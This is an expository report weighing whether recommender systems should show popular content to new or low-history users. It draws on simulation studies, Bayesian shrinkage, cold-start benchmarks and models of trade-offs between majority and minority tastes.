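# Should recommender systems steer users without clear tastes toward popular content?

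## The question, and what recommenders do with users who show no taste

A recommender system is software that chooses which videos, songs, articles or products a user sees, and in what order. Streaming services, shops and social networks depend on these systems because their catalogues are too large for anyone to look through. The systems usually base their choices on what the user has watched, finished, liked or skipped. But every system has some users with little or no such history, and many services show them whatever is popular. Whether services should do this is partly a statistical question and partly a question of what they owe to people who have not made up their minds.

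Services differ in what they show users whose tastes they don't know. Netflix asks new members for a few favourite titles and starts those who skip that step with a "diverse and popular set of titles". TikTok (2023) invites new users to pick categories such as pets or travel, and gives those who pick none a general feed of popular videos. *Our compliance with the Digital Services Act* (Moncrieff, 2023) explains that TikTok users in Europe, even those with a long history on the app, can get popular videos by switching personalisation off, and that a "Refresh" option brings up popular videos as if the user had just signed up. YouTube's homepage shows no recommendations to users without significant watch history, including newcomers who have yet to watch anything, according to its *View, delete, or turn on or off watch history*. These users still have the search bar and the side menu, as YouTube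 notes in its general account of how recommendations work.

### From a history of choices to a list

Netflix says it estimates how likely a member is to enjoy each title, based on her own viewing and ratings, members with similar tastes, and facts about the title such as genre and actors. Matrix factorisation is an older way to compute such an estimate, described in *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (Yao, Halpern and colleagues, 2020). Training gives every film a vector *q* (a list of numbers) and every user a vector *p*, chosen so that the product *p · q* is close to the rating the user gave the film. For a person with a history, the software looks for the *p* that gives the smallest sum of squared gaps (*p · q* − *r*)² across the films she has rated, where *r* is her rating. It then computes *p · q* for every film she has not seen and lists the highest scorers.

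If the vectors have fifty numbers each and the user has rated one film, infinitely many values of *p* reproduce that rating exactly, and they rank the remaining films in very different orders. If she has rated nothing, every *p* fits equally well, so something other than her history has to determine the ranking.

For users who show no taste, a recommender relies on a prior, which is what it assumes about a user before it has any evidence about them. An engineer can write the prior by hand, for example as a rule that newcomers see the most-played songs, or it can result from training without anyone intending it. Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2024) point out in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* that an algorithm may implicitly learn that recommending popular items scores well on whatever measure its designers chose.

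Researchers call it a cold start when a system has little or no data about a user or an item. *Cold-Starts in Generative Recommendation (2026)* tests new users and new items separately, since a model may handle one and fail at the other. This report is concerned with new users. There is no natural cutoff at which a user's cold start ends, but *Recommendation Is a Dish Better Served Warm (2025)* tries to measure one. It holds the test data fixed, varies the number of interactions in the histories, and looks for the point at which standard models begin to give meaningful results.

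### Popularity, and when it counts as a bias

*Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon Music and the University of Amsterdam, defines an item's popularity as the total number of times users have interacted with it. By this measure, one listener who plays a song forty times adds as much to its popularity as forty listeners who each play it once. Other measures count ratings or purchases. All of them record what people did, so whether people liked the item has to be inferred.

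Some products are more popular because they are better, cheaper or more heavily advertised, and some films appeal to a wider audience. Klimashevskaia and colleagues call this skew "natural bias", and it is not a fault in itself. The problem they describe is that recommenders amplify it. A system trained on the skewed data shows popular items more often, people choose what they are shown, and the next round of training data is even more skewed.

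A claim that a system over-represents popular items needs a benchmark. Schirmer and colleagues sort the measures into three families. The first takes the average popularity of everything the system recommends, the second measures how far recommendations concentrate on a few items in the catalogue, and the third compares a user's recommendations with her own history. The best-known measure in the third family is popularity lift, the relative difference between the average popularity of her recommendations and that of her history. If the songs in her history average 1,000 plays and her recommendations average 1,500, the lift is 0.5. Schirmer and colleagues prefer this family, and it is hard to fault for an established user. For a newcomer, however, popularity lift is undefined, because the formula divides by the average of an empty history. It therefore can't be used for the people to whom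 systems most often recommend popular items by default.

Klimashevskaia and colleagues propose using the term "popularity bias" only where the focus on popular items limits the system's value or harms someone. That fits the everyday sense of "bias", but it makes popularity bias bad by definition, so nobody can ask whether it is bad. It is clearer to use the term for over-representation of popular items against a stated benchmark and to argue about harm separately.

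### Three ways of having no clear taste

"Minimal and noisy preferences" is the phrase in which Yao and colleagues put the problem. It runs together three situations.

A woman who has listened to jazz for thirty years opens an account with a new music service. Her preferences are settled but not yet observed. Recommending popular music to her by default is a guess about what she already likes, and a few plays or a short questionnaire will show whether the guess was good.

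A father hands his phone to his daughter on train journeys and sometimes falls asleep with a video running. His preferences are noisy, meaning that he has tastes but his clicks reveal them only with error. The system has plenty of data about him, but it has to decide how much weight to give each piece and how far to rely on an assumption about people in general when the pieces conflict.

Suppose a student who has never listened to classical music gets a free subscription to a concert service. She has not yet formed preferences about this music, so a guess about what she likes cannot be right or wrong in the way it can for the jazz listener. The first pieces she hears may also help form the taste that later data seem to reveal. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users (2024)* models this process mathematically.

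A policy can suit one of these people and fail another. Asking about favourite artists works for the jazz listener, helps the father somewhat, and gets an arbitrary answer from the student. Popular pieces might be a poor guess for the jazz listener and a decent introduction for the student, or they might keep her on the same five famous tunes. In practice, a recommender may be unable to tell the three apart, because a newcomer with firm tastes and someone with none both leave a short, scattered history in the logs.

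### Guessing and pushing

"The system steers new users toward popular content" can mean that the system predicts they will like popular content, or that it makes them more likely to consume it. The prediction is correct if they do like it, but the system can affect what they consume whether or not it predicted anything. Yao and colleagues open by asking whether a food recommender causes unhealthy eating or merely reflects what its users want to eat.

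*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimates that recommending a title to the average American Netflix user triples the chance that she watches it. The estimate comes from a model of daily viewing choices, fitted to two million users and about 7,000 titles, with a separate term for the effect of being recommended. Zielnicki and colleagues checked the model against a randomised experiment that raised or lowered the share of recommendations from different categories. The model's predictions of how viewers would substitute one title for another correlated at 0.86 with the experimental results.

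Tripling is a large increase, but the average user's chance of watching any one of 7,000 titles on a given day is tiny to begin with. Zielnicki and colleagues also compared a user whom the system chose for a title, and who saw it recommended, with an average user who did not see the recommendation. The chosen user's existing inclination to watch accounted for 51.3% of the difference in their chances of watching, the greater effect of recommendations on well-chosen users for 41.9%, and mere exposure for 6.8%.

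Those proportions describe users whom Netflix knows, and they should not carry over to new users. Matching a title to a person requires knowing something about that person. Without that knowledge, a recommender can only guess from what people in general like and rely on the effect of exposure, so recommending popular titles by default depends on exposure much more than an ordinary recommendation does. A hit series may be an excellent guess for a newcomer but still a nearly useless recommendation, because she would have found it by herself. Klimashevskaia and colleagues list this among the drawbacks for businesses, which use their recommendations on things that customers might have bought anyway.

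### Simulated users who choose at random

Yao and colleagues at Google wanted to separate the system's contribution from the user's. This is hard to do by observing real people, because their preferences are hidden and mix with whatever the system shows them. So they had artificial users interact with real recommendation models. The model turns the user's history into a short list of items, the user picks one and gives feedback, the pick joins the history, and the cycle repeats. The sequence of items shown and chosen is the user's trajectory.

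The researchers deliberately made the artificial users simple. They argue that a realistic imitation of a human is at least as hard to build as a good recommender, and that simple users are better for testing one. One type picked from the list at random, another favoured items near the top, and a "lazy" type always took the top item. None of these had any taste, so they could not have caused any regular rise or fall in the popularity of their items. Other types were built to like or dislike popular items.

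The first model was a matrix factorisation recommender trained on MovieLens 1M, a public dataset of about a million ratings of 3,952 films by 6,040 people. Each simulated user began with a real person's history, chose at random for 150 steps and rated every film positively. The first recommendation was much more popular than the films in the history. The popularity of recommendations then fell in almost every trajectory, and by the last step it was below the average for the run. The recommender gave fewer popular films to users who rated them badly and more to users who rated them well. Users' choices had a smaller effect than their ratings.

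The second model was a large production system that the paper does not name. It was a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence step by step, and it predicted a user's next item out of millions. Each simulated user started with only one item, drawn at random from the catalogue. The researchers expressed popularity as a percentile, so an item at the 80th percentile was used more heavily than 80% of the catalogue.

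For users who chose at random, the starting item stood on average at the 49.6th percentile. The first recommendation raised popularity by 33.5 percentile points. After 50 steps the average was 82.8. Nearly the whole climb therefore happened at once, and the average then stayed almost level, with a very slight downward slope. The "lazy" users saw a somewhat larger first jump, of 37.5 points. When Yao and colleagues divided the random choosers by the popularity of their starting item, this came out:

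| Popularity of the starting item | Average start (percentile) | Change at first recommendation | Average after 50 steps | Trajectories sloping upward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 13.8 | +66.1 | 81.9 | 44.6% |
| Second quarter | 37.1 | +45.9 | 82.4 | 44.2% |
| Third quarter | 62.5 | +20.1 | 82.9 | 38.8% |
| Highest quarter | 88.4 | −1.5 | 84.0 | 36.3% |

Users ended up with similarly popular recommendations whether they started with an obscure item or a well-known one. For those who started with one of the most popular items, the first recommendation was slightly less popular than that item.

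An item at the 83rd percentile of popularity is less popular than it sounds. In a catalogue of millions, about 170,000 of every million items are more popular, so the system was not recommending the biggest hits to users without clear tastes. The comparison with the starting item also exaggerates the jump. Most viewing is concentrated in a small part of the catalogue, so an item drawn at random is far more obscure than one a person typically watches. Compared with what people usually watch, the 83rd percentile might not be high at all.

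Among the random choosers, about 41% of trajectories still sloped upward after the first jump, and Yao and colleagues stress how much users with identical behaviour differed. Chance explains a good part of those differences. If popularity only scattered around a fixed level, with the 20-point spread they report at the fiftieth step, half of all lines fitted through 50 such points would slope upward, and nine in ten would have slopes between about −0.32 and +0.32 points per step. The reported range is −0.43 to +0.44, so some individual drift is probably real, but the 41% shows little more than that no steady trend followed the first step.

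The contrast with the film model, where popularity jumped and then declined, is hard to interpret because the two runs differed in algorithm, starting histories and scale. The film run counted ratings, while the production run used percentiles. The simulation also never recommended an item the user had already taken, so with fewer than 4,000 films and 150 steps, some of the decline may have occurred because the user had already taken many of the most popular films. The researchers acknowledge this constraint for small datasets.

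Users with a built-in preference had some influence on the production system. Those who strongly liked popular items soon reached the most popular ones, while those who strongly disliked popular items drifted toward moderately popular ones. For the second group, the starting item still had an effect after 20 steps.

To explain the random choosers' results, Yao and colleagues suggest that in some cases the model either reacts strongly to pure noise, or ignores the starting item and treats a fairly popular item as a good prior. The table supports the second explanation, because if the model were mainly reacting to noise, the endpoint should depend on the noise, and on average it hardly does. Both explanations could still hold, the second for the average and the first for the trajectories that vary more than chance would allow. The figures also measure only popularity, so a model that followed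 an obscure fishing video with a well-known fishing video would produce the same table while making good use of the starting item.

None of this settles what the system ought to do, and the researchers leave the question open. They write that it becomes less clear what kind of trajectory a recommender should create once one looks beyond a single recommendation, and they ask, "is popular content a reasonable assumption for users with otherwise minimal and noisy preferences?" Their random choosers can't be used to answer this, because a user with no taste is neither pleased nor disappointed by recommendations at the 83rd percentile.

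### Retraining, newer systems and live platforms

Yao and colleagues also kept each model fixed during a run. The user's history grew at every step, but the model did not learn from the new choices. The researchers argue that commercial systems very rarely retrain after every interaction, which is a fair defense for a run of 50 steps. But this design leaves out the slower loop in which many users' choices enter the next round of training.

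Other simulations restore that loop. *T-RECS (2021)*, a toolkit for such experiments, repeats earlier work by Chaney and colleagues, which found that users' behaviour becomes more alike when recommenders learn from choices that earlier recommendations influenced. The toolkit runs the experiment both with a single round of training and with repeated rounds. *The Diversity Paradox revisited (2026)* retrains its recommender at the end of each interval of the simulation. Its users are more realistic than random choosers because they draw on what is popular overall, on their own past purchases and on unfamiliar items. But since these users are already drawn to popular items, a rise in popularity can't be attributed to the recommender alone. Some simulations now use language models as users. In *SimUSER (2025)*, simulated viewers who saw only action and horror films came to rate those genres higher.

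Two later studies, the closest to the production experiment, used a live platform. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel, 2025) opened a starting video in a fresh browser with no login, cookies or history, then used a program to scroll through the next 50 short videos, watching each for 3 seconds, 15 seconds or up to a minute. Across some 4,500 starting videos, views and likes rose sharply at the first recommendation and then levelled off. Yao and colleagues had found the same pattern, but here it appeared in a system that retrains and that real people use. A companion study, *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms* (Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal, 2025), found the same abrupt rise in Shorts and a gradual one in ordinary long videos.

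More than half of the starting videos in the Shorts study came from searches on the South China Sea dispute and the 2024 election in Taiwan, and the recommendations shifted almost immediately from those subjects to entertainment. This change of subject explains part of the jump in views. But views also rose when the study started from general-interest videos, which were mostly entertainment already.

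Recommenders have also changed since 2020. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models (2026)* reports that off-the-shelf language models often show weaker popularity bias than traditional systems and can ease the cold-start problem, though they may also amplify the bias. The 83rd percentile figure comes from one system at one time, but the abrupt first step has been observed again.

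### Four answers

Some would start with popular content, arguing that what most people like is the best available guess when nothing is known about a person, and move away from it as evidence comes in. Others would correct for popularity, arguing that past consumption partly reflects what people were shown. Schirmer and colleagues do this by matching the popularity of recommendations to each user's own history. A third group would first find out the user's taste, by asking or by trying things out. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems (2024)* uses simulated newcomers to YouTube Music to compare ways of asking. A fourth group rejects popularity as the standard for such users and would rely on an editor's judgement or a shared culture instead, or recommend nothing, as YouTube's homepage does.

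## The case for starting from what most people like

The popularity default means recommending popular items when evidence about a user's own taste is weak. The argument for it has three premises. The first is that a recommender should show a user what she will most probably like. The second is that, without evidence about her, the best estimate is that she will like what people in general like. The third is that popularity, meaning the number of people who have played, bought or rated an item, measures what people in general like. So a newcomer should see popular items until her own behaviour indicates different tastes.

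The first premise roughly describes what a recommender is for, and most of the disagreement concerns the other two. The second premise assumes that a new user is like a random draw from existing users, but a grandmother joining a video app used mostly by teenagers is not. It also assumes that the system has to guess her tastes, when it could ask her. The third premise infers what people liked from what they did, but people can only choose among things they have come across.

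### Deriving the default from Bayes' rule

The default follows mathematically from all three premises. Bayes' rule combines a prior with new evidence, weighting each by its reliability. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) use it in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* to explain why recommenders fall back on hits. The paper mainly covers a Netflix experiment in which better algorithms moved viewing from the biggest hits toward moderately popular titles, but an appendix describes a recommender that does its statistics correctly and still favours hits.

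In this model, a person's enjoyment of a title is μ + θ, where μ is the title's general appeal, which is the same for everyone, and θ is personal. Across people, θ follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ². The recommender has the value of μ but only a noisy signal of θ, called η, such as a click on a similar title. The signal's precision, *a*, is one divided by the variance of the noise, so a very noisy signal has an *a* near zero.

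Before any signal arrives, the best estimate of θ is zero, and that estimate has precision 1/σ². Bayes' rule takes the average of zero and η, weighted by their precisions, which gives *a*η / (*a* + 1/σ²). Multiplying top and bottom by σ² and adding the general appeal gives each title's score:

score = μ + *w* · η, where *w* = *a*σ² / (1 + *a*σ²)

The weight *w* is between 0 and 1. The formula applies what statisticians call shrinkage, which moves an uncertain estimate toward the average, and moves it further when the evidence is weaker.

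Take a hit with a general appeal of 1 and a lesser-known title with a general appeal of 0, and let σ² be 1. A user's early clicks give a signal of 0 for the hit and 1.5 for the other title. If the system took the clicks at face value, the lesser title would win by 1.5 to 1. With shrinkage, the result depends on how precise the clicks are:

| Precision *a* | Weight *w* | Score of the hit | Score of the lesser title | Recommendation |
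|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Hit |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.5 | Hit |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.0 | Tie |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1 | 1.2 | Lesser title |

As *a* approaches zero, so does *w*, and each score approaches the title's general appeal. Everyone then gets the hit, whatever they have clicked on. Under the same formula, the default ends as a user's plays accumulate, because the precisions of independent signals add up. If each play has a precision of 0.5 and the average signal stays at 1.5, the less popular title ties with the hit at the fourth play and wins from the fifth.

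The best guess can still be wrong for many people. In this example, the hit is the better title for about 76% of people, so recommending it without any information about users' tastes is wrong for about one person in four. If the catalogue holds a hundred lesser titles instead of one, the hit is the favourite of only about 8% of people. It is still the right choice for a stranger, because each of the others is the favourite of fewer than 1%. But a system that keeps recommending the hit after it has evidence of a user's tastes misses many chances to recommend something that user would like more.

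The derivation assumes both disputed premises. Aridor and colleagues let the recommender observe general appeal directly, so it cannot err by relying on popularity, and they give it a correct prior, so the user really is drawn from the population it assumes. They also built the model to describe improving technology, with precision depending on the quality of the algorithm and the amount of data on each title. Extending the model to newcomers, who have little data of their own, is natural, but their experiment did not test this. The dependence on title data also puts less popular titles at a disadvantage, because fewer people have watched them and the system therefore gives a signal about them less weight than an equally strong signal about a hit.

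Working recommenders contain something like this shrinkage even when nobody intended it. Engineers routinely train them with "weight decay", a penalty on the size of the numbers in the vectors that represent users and items. In *On the Role of Weight Decay in Collaborative Filtering*, Loveland, Ju and colleagues (2025) found that this penalty makes the length of an item's vector track the item's popularity, because popular items get frequent training updates that counteract the penalty and obscure items do not. When they removed weight decay, accuracy fell, and on two of their four datasets a sophisticated training method did worse than a much older one. When they set the vector lengths from popularity at the start, models trained without weight decay did as well as or better than models trained with it. So popularity helps to predict behaviour even for users with a history. However, stronger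 weight decay improved the rankings of popular items and worsened those of unpopular ones.

### How well popularity predicts when data are scarce

Researchers commonly use a list of the most popular items as a baseline in their experiments, and for new users it is often hard to beat. Recent evidence comes from Lemdiasova and Zmanovskii (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM-based Rerankers in Cold-Start Recommender Systems*. They sampled 500 people from a dataset of film ratings and treated them as new users, repeating the process three times with different random seeds. Each method picked ten films for each person from a catalogue of 49,157. A method scored a hit if the person had given at least one of those films four stars or more.

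| Method | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| Films with the most ratings | 0.268 |
| Films whose descriptions resemble the user's profile | 0.101 |
| Films drawn at random | 0.023 |
| Lemdiasova and Zmanovskii's own method | 0.008 |

Their own method used a small language model to re-sort a shortlist of films by how well each description fitted a short profile of the user. Popularity scored more than thirty times higher, but almost anything would have beaten this method, which did worse than chance. The model's makers had trained it to match web searches with passages of text, and here it put one of the same three films first for all 500 people. The fairer comparison is between 0.268 and 0.101, though even there popularity's rival was a small off-the-shelf model.

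Other figures in the paper are hard to believe. Lemdiasova and Zmanovskii report that 50 films drawn at random included 49.5% of the films a user liked, although 50 films make up only 0.1% of the catalogue. At least part of the test must have used a much smaller pool than the one they describe, so the hit rates may be unreliable too. The test also favours popular films, because people can only give four stars to films they have seen, and they have mostly seen popular ones. Lemdiasova and Zmanovskii give this as one reason popularity did well, and add that a count pooling many people's behaviour is stable. They suggest combining popularity with personalisation, with half the weight on popularity as a starting point.

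*Combating data scarcity in recommendation services* (2026) describes a similar test on MovieLens-1M, in which recommending popular films also worked better for users with no history. The personalised method relied partly on learning styles that the researchers had assigned to users at random, so some of its information was noise. They also point out that their measure counts a recommended film as a failure if the user never rated it, even if she would have enjoyed it. This penalises methods that suggest unfamiliar films. They expect personalised methods to do better once a user has rated one to five films, which fits the formula above.

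How a service counts popularity also matters. In *A Re-visit of the Popularity Baseline in Recommender Systems*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2020) tried to predict the last film that each of 29,431 MovieLens users had rated. The ten films with the most ratings of all time included the right one in 4.6% of cases, and the ten with the most ratings in the month before included it in 8.5%. (These percentages are lower than Lemdiasova and Zmanovskii's because only one film per user counted as correct.) Some of the gain arose because the all-time list, as usually tested, could include films that came out after the user had left. A live service cannot recommend unreleased films, so it would gain less from using recent ratings. Still, a default based on lifetime totals is probably weaker than one based on recent ratings, and researchers who test the lifetime version may underrate popularity as a default.

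I would put little weight on any single one of these numbers.

Together they support the modest claim that, for users with no history, a popularity list finds something the user liked far more often than chance does, and simple personalisation can easily do worse than that list.

### Light users and popular items

In his 1963 "theory of exposure", the sociologist William McPhee proposed that hits draw a disproportionate share of their audience from people who consume little in the field. Someone who sees three films a year mostly sees well-known ones, while people who choose obscure films tend to know many alternatives. Elberse (2008) applied the theory to online markets in *Should You Invest in the Long Tail?* If McPhee was right, popular items suit users with the shortest histories particularly well.

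Elberse tested this on six months of rentals from Quickflix, an Australian DVD-by-mail service. Customers who rented at least one title from the most popular tenth of the catalogue averaged 20 rentals. Those who rented at least one from the most obscure tenth averaged 50, and even they took about a third of their rentals from the most popular tenth. Part of the gap in averages exists because someone who rents 50 films has more chances to pick an obscure one.

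Goel, Broder and colleagues (2010), in *Anatomy of the Long Tail*, tested whether McPhee's pattern arises only because heavy users consume more. They simulated users who consumed as much as real people did but picked items purely in proportion to popularity, never the same one twice. The simulated heavy users also reached further into the catalogue, because they ran out of hits. But in ratings from some 430,000 Netflix users and two million Yahoo! Music users, light users took more from the popular end than the simulation predicted, and heavy users took more from the obscure end. The amount people consume therefore does not fully explain McPhee's pattern.

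This pattern holds only on average, though. The correlation between how much people consumed and how obscure their choices were was only 0.2 for films and 0.1 for music. Nearly everyone also had some unusual tastes, and 85% of the Netflix users gave a high rating to at least one film outside the 3,000 most popular, roughly the stock of a large video shop. So while it makes sense to start with popular items when a user has a short history, that history is a poor reason to stick to them.

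Ji and colleagues found that their recent-popularity list worked best for the least active group in their data, people with 20 to 34 ratings. Similarly, *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2019) reports that the MovieLens users with the most obscure tastes had rated the most films. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025), which splits users of three services into active and less active halves, also reports that niche tastes are more common among very active users. But some users in the less active half have niche tastes too, and their choices are slightly more obscure than those of active users with niche tastes.

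New users are also not always light users. The woman who has listened to jazz for thirty years is a heavy listener with an empty account. MovieLens leaves out anyone with fewer than 20 ratings, and Goel and colleagues dropped Netflix users with fewer than 10, so none of these studies covers people when the default matters most. Still, light users outnumber heavy ones on most services, so a randomly chosen newcomer will probably turn out to be light, and the default will suit her better than it suits the jazz listener.

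There is more direct evidence about people who are new to a style of music. *Familiarizing with Music* (Moscati, Afchar and colleagues, 2025) studied listeners on the streaming service Deezer who began playing a style they had not played for at least six months. They started with tracks that were more popular than the rest of the style and less typical of it, then moved to less popular and more typical ones. A recommender that started with popular tracks and then introduced less popular ones would follow the same path. However, Deezer's own playlists and recommendations may have led listeners to the popular tracks, which weakens the evidence. And because the popular tracks were less typical, a newcomer who hears only those gets a skewed idea of the style.

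### Familiarity and trust

A new user can judge whether a service is any good only by the items she recognises. If it recommends ten unknown titles, she cannot tell whether they were chosen well or at random. Klimashevskaia and colleagues make this argument in their survey, writing that recommendations that are too obscure may fail to interest people, while some popular ones can make a list feel familiar and help users trust the rest. They note that Netflix has described adding a "healthy dose" of unpersonalised popularity to its video ranking.

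Unlike the Bayesian reason for the default, this one can hold even if the user doesn't want to watch the popular title. Recommending a film she loved last year doesn't help her choose something for tonight, but it is good evidence that the service understands her. Familiarity may also add to enjoyment directly. Moscati and colleagues cite research in which people preferred familiar music to unfamiliar music, and later work in which liking rose with familiarity up to a peak and then fell.

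The argument from trust supports showing far fewer hits than a full page. Two or three recognisable titles among ten might be enough to earn trust, and the peak in liking suggests that more could backfire. The evidence is also thin. Klimashevskaia and colleagues found that almost all research on popularity in recommendations uses computer experiments. Very few studies involve real users, and only real users can report whether they trust a system.

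### Does recommending what everyone knows add anything?

One objection to the Bayesian argument is that it ranks titles by how much a newcomer would enjoy them, not by how much the recommendation changes, and she would often have found the hit by herself. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that she has a 50% chance of liking the biggest hit and an 80% chance of coming across it anyway. Recommending it then has a 10% chance (0.5 × 0.2) of giving her something she likes and would otherwise have missed. For a moderately popular title that she has a 40% chance of liking and a 30% chance of finding on her own, the figure is 28%. For an obscure title that she has a 10% chance of liking and a 1% chance of finding, it is about 10%.

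On these numbers, the objection rules out defaulting to the biggest hits, but not to titles that many people like and not everyone has heard of. Aridor and colleagues cite a supporting estimate from Netflix that recommendations there add the most viewing for moderately popular titles. That estimate covers users the system already knows, so it can match those titles to the right people. For users it doesn't know, the best level of popularity may be somewhat higher.

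How much the objection matters also depends on the user. Meyer (2012), in *Recommender systems in industrial contexts*, a thesis written at the telecoms company Orange, argues that recommending popular items to heavy users "might be not so useful", since they probably know those items already. But he calls it "illusory" to personalise recommendations of obscure items for light users about whom the system knows little. His strategy is to recommend popular items to light users and obscure ones to heavy users, personalising the choice in both cases. McPhee's theory suggests why this could work. Someone who rarely watches films has heard of fewer of them, so she may not know about last year's well-liked thriller.

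### One good guess and a list of ten

In Aridor and colleagues' model, the system recommends a single title, but most services show a list. Filling a list with the ten titles most likely to appeal individually can be a mistake, because they may all fail for the same reason. If the ten most popular films on a service are superhero films, a newcomer who dislikes superheroes won't like any of them.

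Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, work out the best list for a user who will pick only one item. In their example, the user wants a romance with probability 0.7 and an action film with probability 0.3. Films of the wrong genre are worth nothing to her. Films of the right genre vary in value, and the system cannot tell in advance which ones she will like most. Any romance is a better guess than any action film, so ranking films one by one fills a ten-film list with romances. But she watches only the best film on the list, so a tenth romance adds little to the first nine, while a first action film gives her something worth watching if she wanted action.

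If film values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the best of *n* films in the right genre is worth 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n* on average. A list of ten romances is therefore worth 0.7 × 2.93 = 2.05. A list of seven romances and three action films is worth 0.7 × 2.59 + 0.3 × 1.83 = 2.37, the highest value for any split of ten. The mixed list is about 15% better, even though each action film is individually a worse guess than a romance.

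The best mixture depends on how much films within a genre differ in value. If their values are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, the same calculation gives six romances and four action films, because a few films from a genre are enough to include a good one. If a rare film is worth far more than the rest, it helps to keep adding films from the genre the user is more likely to prefer, and the best list can have nine romances and one action film.

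This corrects the first premise of the argument for the default. The system should choose the list most likely to contain something the user will like, which is a different task from choosing the ten items the user is most likely to like. It still has to rely on what people in general like. For a user it knows nothing about, the 0.7 and 0.3 have to come from the shares of other users who prefer each genre, and within a genre the system has no better guide than general appeal. The result is a list of popular items of several kinds, much like the "diverse and popular" titles Netflix first shows members who name no favourites. Lemdiasova and Zmanovskii's popularity baseline, which recommended the same ten most-rated films to everyone, scored 0.268. Their test counted a list as a success if the user liked even one film, so a list spread across genres might well have scored higher.

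When a user consumes the whole list, though, as when a music service plays ten songs in a row, the best list in Peng and colleagues' model contains only the type the user is most likely to want. They warn against taking this as advice, because the model leaves out other reasons for variety, including that people may enjoy it.

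## The case for correcting the pull toward popular items

If a service recommends hits to every newcomer and four in five newcomers like hits, it is right 80% of the time. But all the mistakes fall on the remaining fifth, who get poor recommendations at every visit until the system learns their tastes. These are minority-taste users, whose favourite items differ from most people's. The makers of those items lose too, because the people most likely to enjoy their work never come across it. In the thesis *Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, Abdollahpouri (2020) treats the two losses as parts of one problem and argues that a recommender should serve both groups.

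People who take this position object to judging a recommender by its average performance, though they can accept that popular items are the best single guess for a user whose tastes are unknown. Li (2023), in *Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems*, traces the neglect of unusual users to the ordinary practice of training recommenders to minimize the average error across all users. Excellent results for a large group can then hide poor results for a small one.

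### A well-meaning recommender with a blurred view

A recommender can neglect minority tastes even if its only aim is to please its users. Haupt (2025) derives this from a small model in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*. The model has two types of user, a majority and a minority, and one item for each type. A user gets a value of 1 from her own type's item and 0 from the other. The recommender knows the size of each group but not which one she belongs to. It receives a noisy signal about her, such as a few clicks, and picks the item more likely to please her.

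Take 1,000 users, 200 of them in the minority. The signal is a number that follows a bell curve, centred on 0 for minority users and on 1 for majority users, with the same standard deviation κ for both. This κ is the noise. The majority is four times as large, so the minority item is the better guess only if the signal is at least four times as likely to come from a minority user as from a majority user. Comparing the heights of the two curves turns this condition into a cut-off:

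s* = 1/2 − κ² ln 4

Users with a signal below the cut-off s* get the minority item. If the groups were equally large, s* would be 1/2, halfway between the two centres. The term κ² ln 4 moves s* away from the majority's centre, and further as the noise grows, much as shrinkage moves Aridor and colleagues' recommender toward the hit.

| Noise κ | Cut-off | Minority users who get their item | Majority users who get theirs | Share of all users given the minority item |
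|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.41 | 95% | 99% | 19.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 62% | 95% | 16.0% |
| 1 | −0.89 | 19% | 97% | 6.1% |
| 2 | −5.05 | 0.6% | 99.9% | 0.2% |

The noise is equally large for both groups, but it mostly harms the minority. At noise 0.5, 76 minority users miss their item while only 36 majority users get it by mistake, so 160 people receive it instead of 200. The numbers differ because the cut-off is further from the majority's centre than from the minority's, and a bell curve falls away faster further from its centre. The majority does slightly better at noise 1 than at 0.5 because the recommender then rarely recommends the minority item.

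If the signal is pure noise, both types are equally likely to produce it, so the odds stay at four to one whatever the signal, and everyone gets the majority item. This is the popularity default for a newcomer about whom the system has no information.

Haupt states the result more generally, as a theorem that the minority item's share cannot exceed the minority's share of users under any "symmetric" error, meaning one whose pattern for one group mirrors its pattern for the other. The theorem holds when the errors follow a bell curve, but not in general. Suppose the signal is a label that is right for 90% of users in each group. It then marks 180 minority users and 80 majority users as minority. Most of those 260 people belong to the minority, so the recommender should give all of them the minority item, which reaches 26% of users instead of 20%. In each group, 90% of users get the item they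 prefer. If the label's accuracy falls below 80%, however, most of the people it marks as minority are in the majority, so the recommender gives everyone the majority item and no minority users get the item they prefer.

Uneven errors can favour the minority too. Suppose the only signal is whether a user skips a hit. All 200 minority users skip it because they dislike it, and 200 of the 800 majority users skip it because they have heard it too often. Someone who skips is equally likely to be of either type. If the recommender breaks the tie in the minority's favour, 400 people get the minority item, twice the number of minority users. Every minority user gets what she wants, but only 75% of majority users do. Haupt proves that the minority item's share of recommendations can't be more than double the minority's share of users. At least half the people who receive the minority item must belong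 to the minority, because otherwise the recommender would please more of those people by giving them the majority item.

Whether noise hurts users with minority tastes therefore depends on whose behavior shows their tastes more clearly, theirs or other users'. A listener who searches for an obscure pianist by name is easy to identify, while one who plays whatever is on the front page is hard to tell apart from other listeners.

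### Pleasing more people or pleasing them equally

At a noise level of 1, the recommender that satisfies the most users succeeds with only 19% of the minority. Setting the cut-off at 1/2, regardless of group size, would give both groups a 69% success rate. The cut-off could also go between the two, for example by counting each success with a minority user as two.

| Rule at noise 1 | Minority pleased | Majority pleased | All users pleased |
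|---|---|---|---|
| Majority item for everyone | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Please as many users as possible | 19% | 97% | 81% |
| Count minority successes twice | 42% | 88% | 79% |
| Ignore group size | 69% | 69% | 69% |

A rule that ignores group size pleases about 101 more minority users and disappoints about 223 more majority users. People can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which rule to use, so the dispute over popular defaults is partly about how to divide good recommendations between the two groups.

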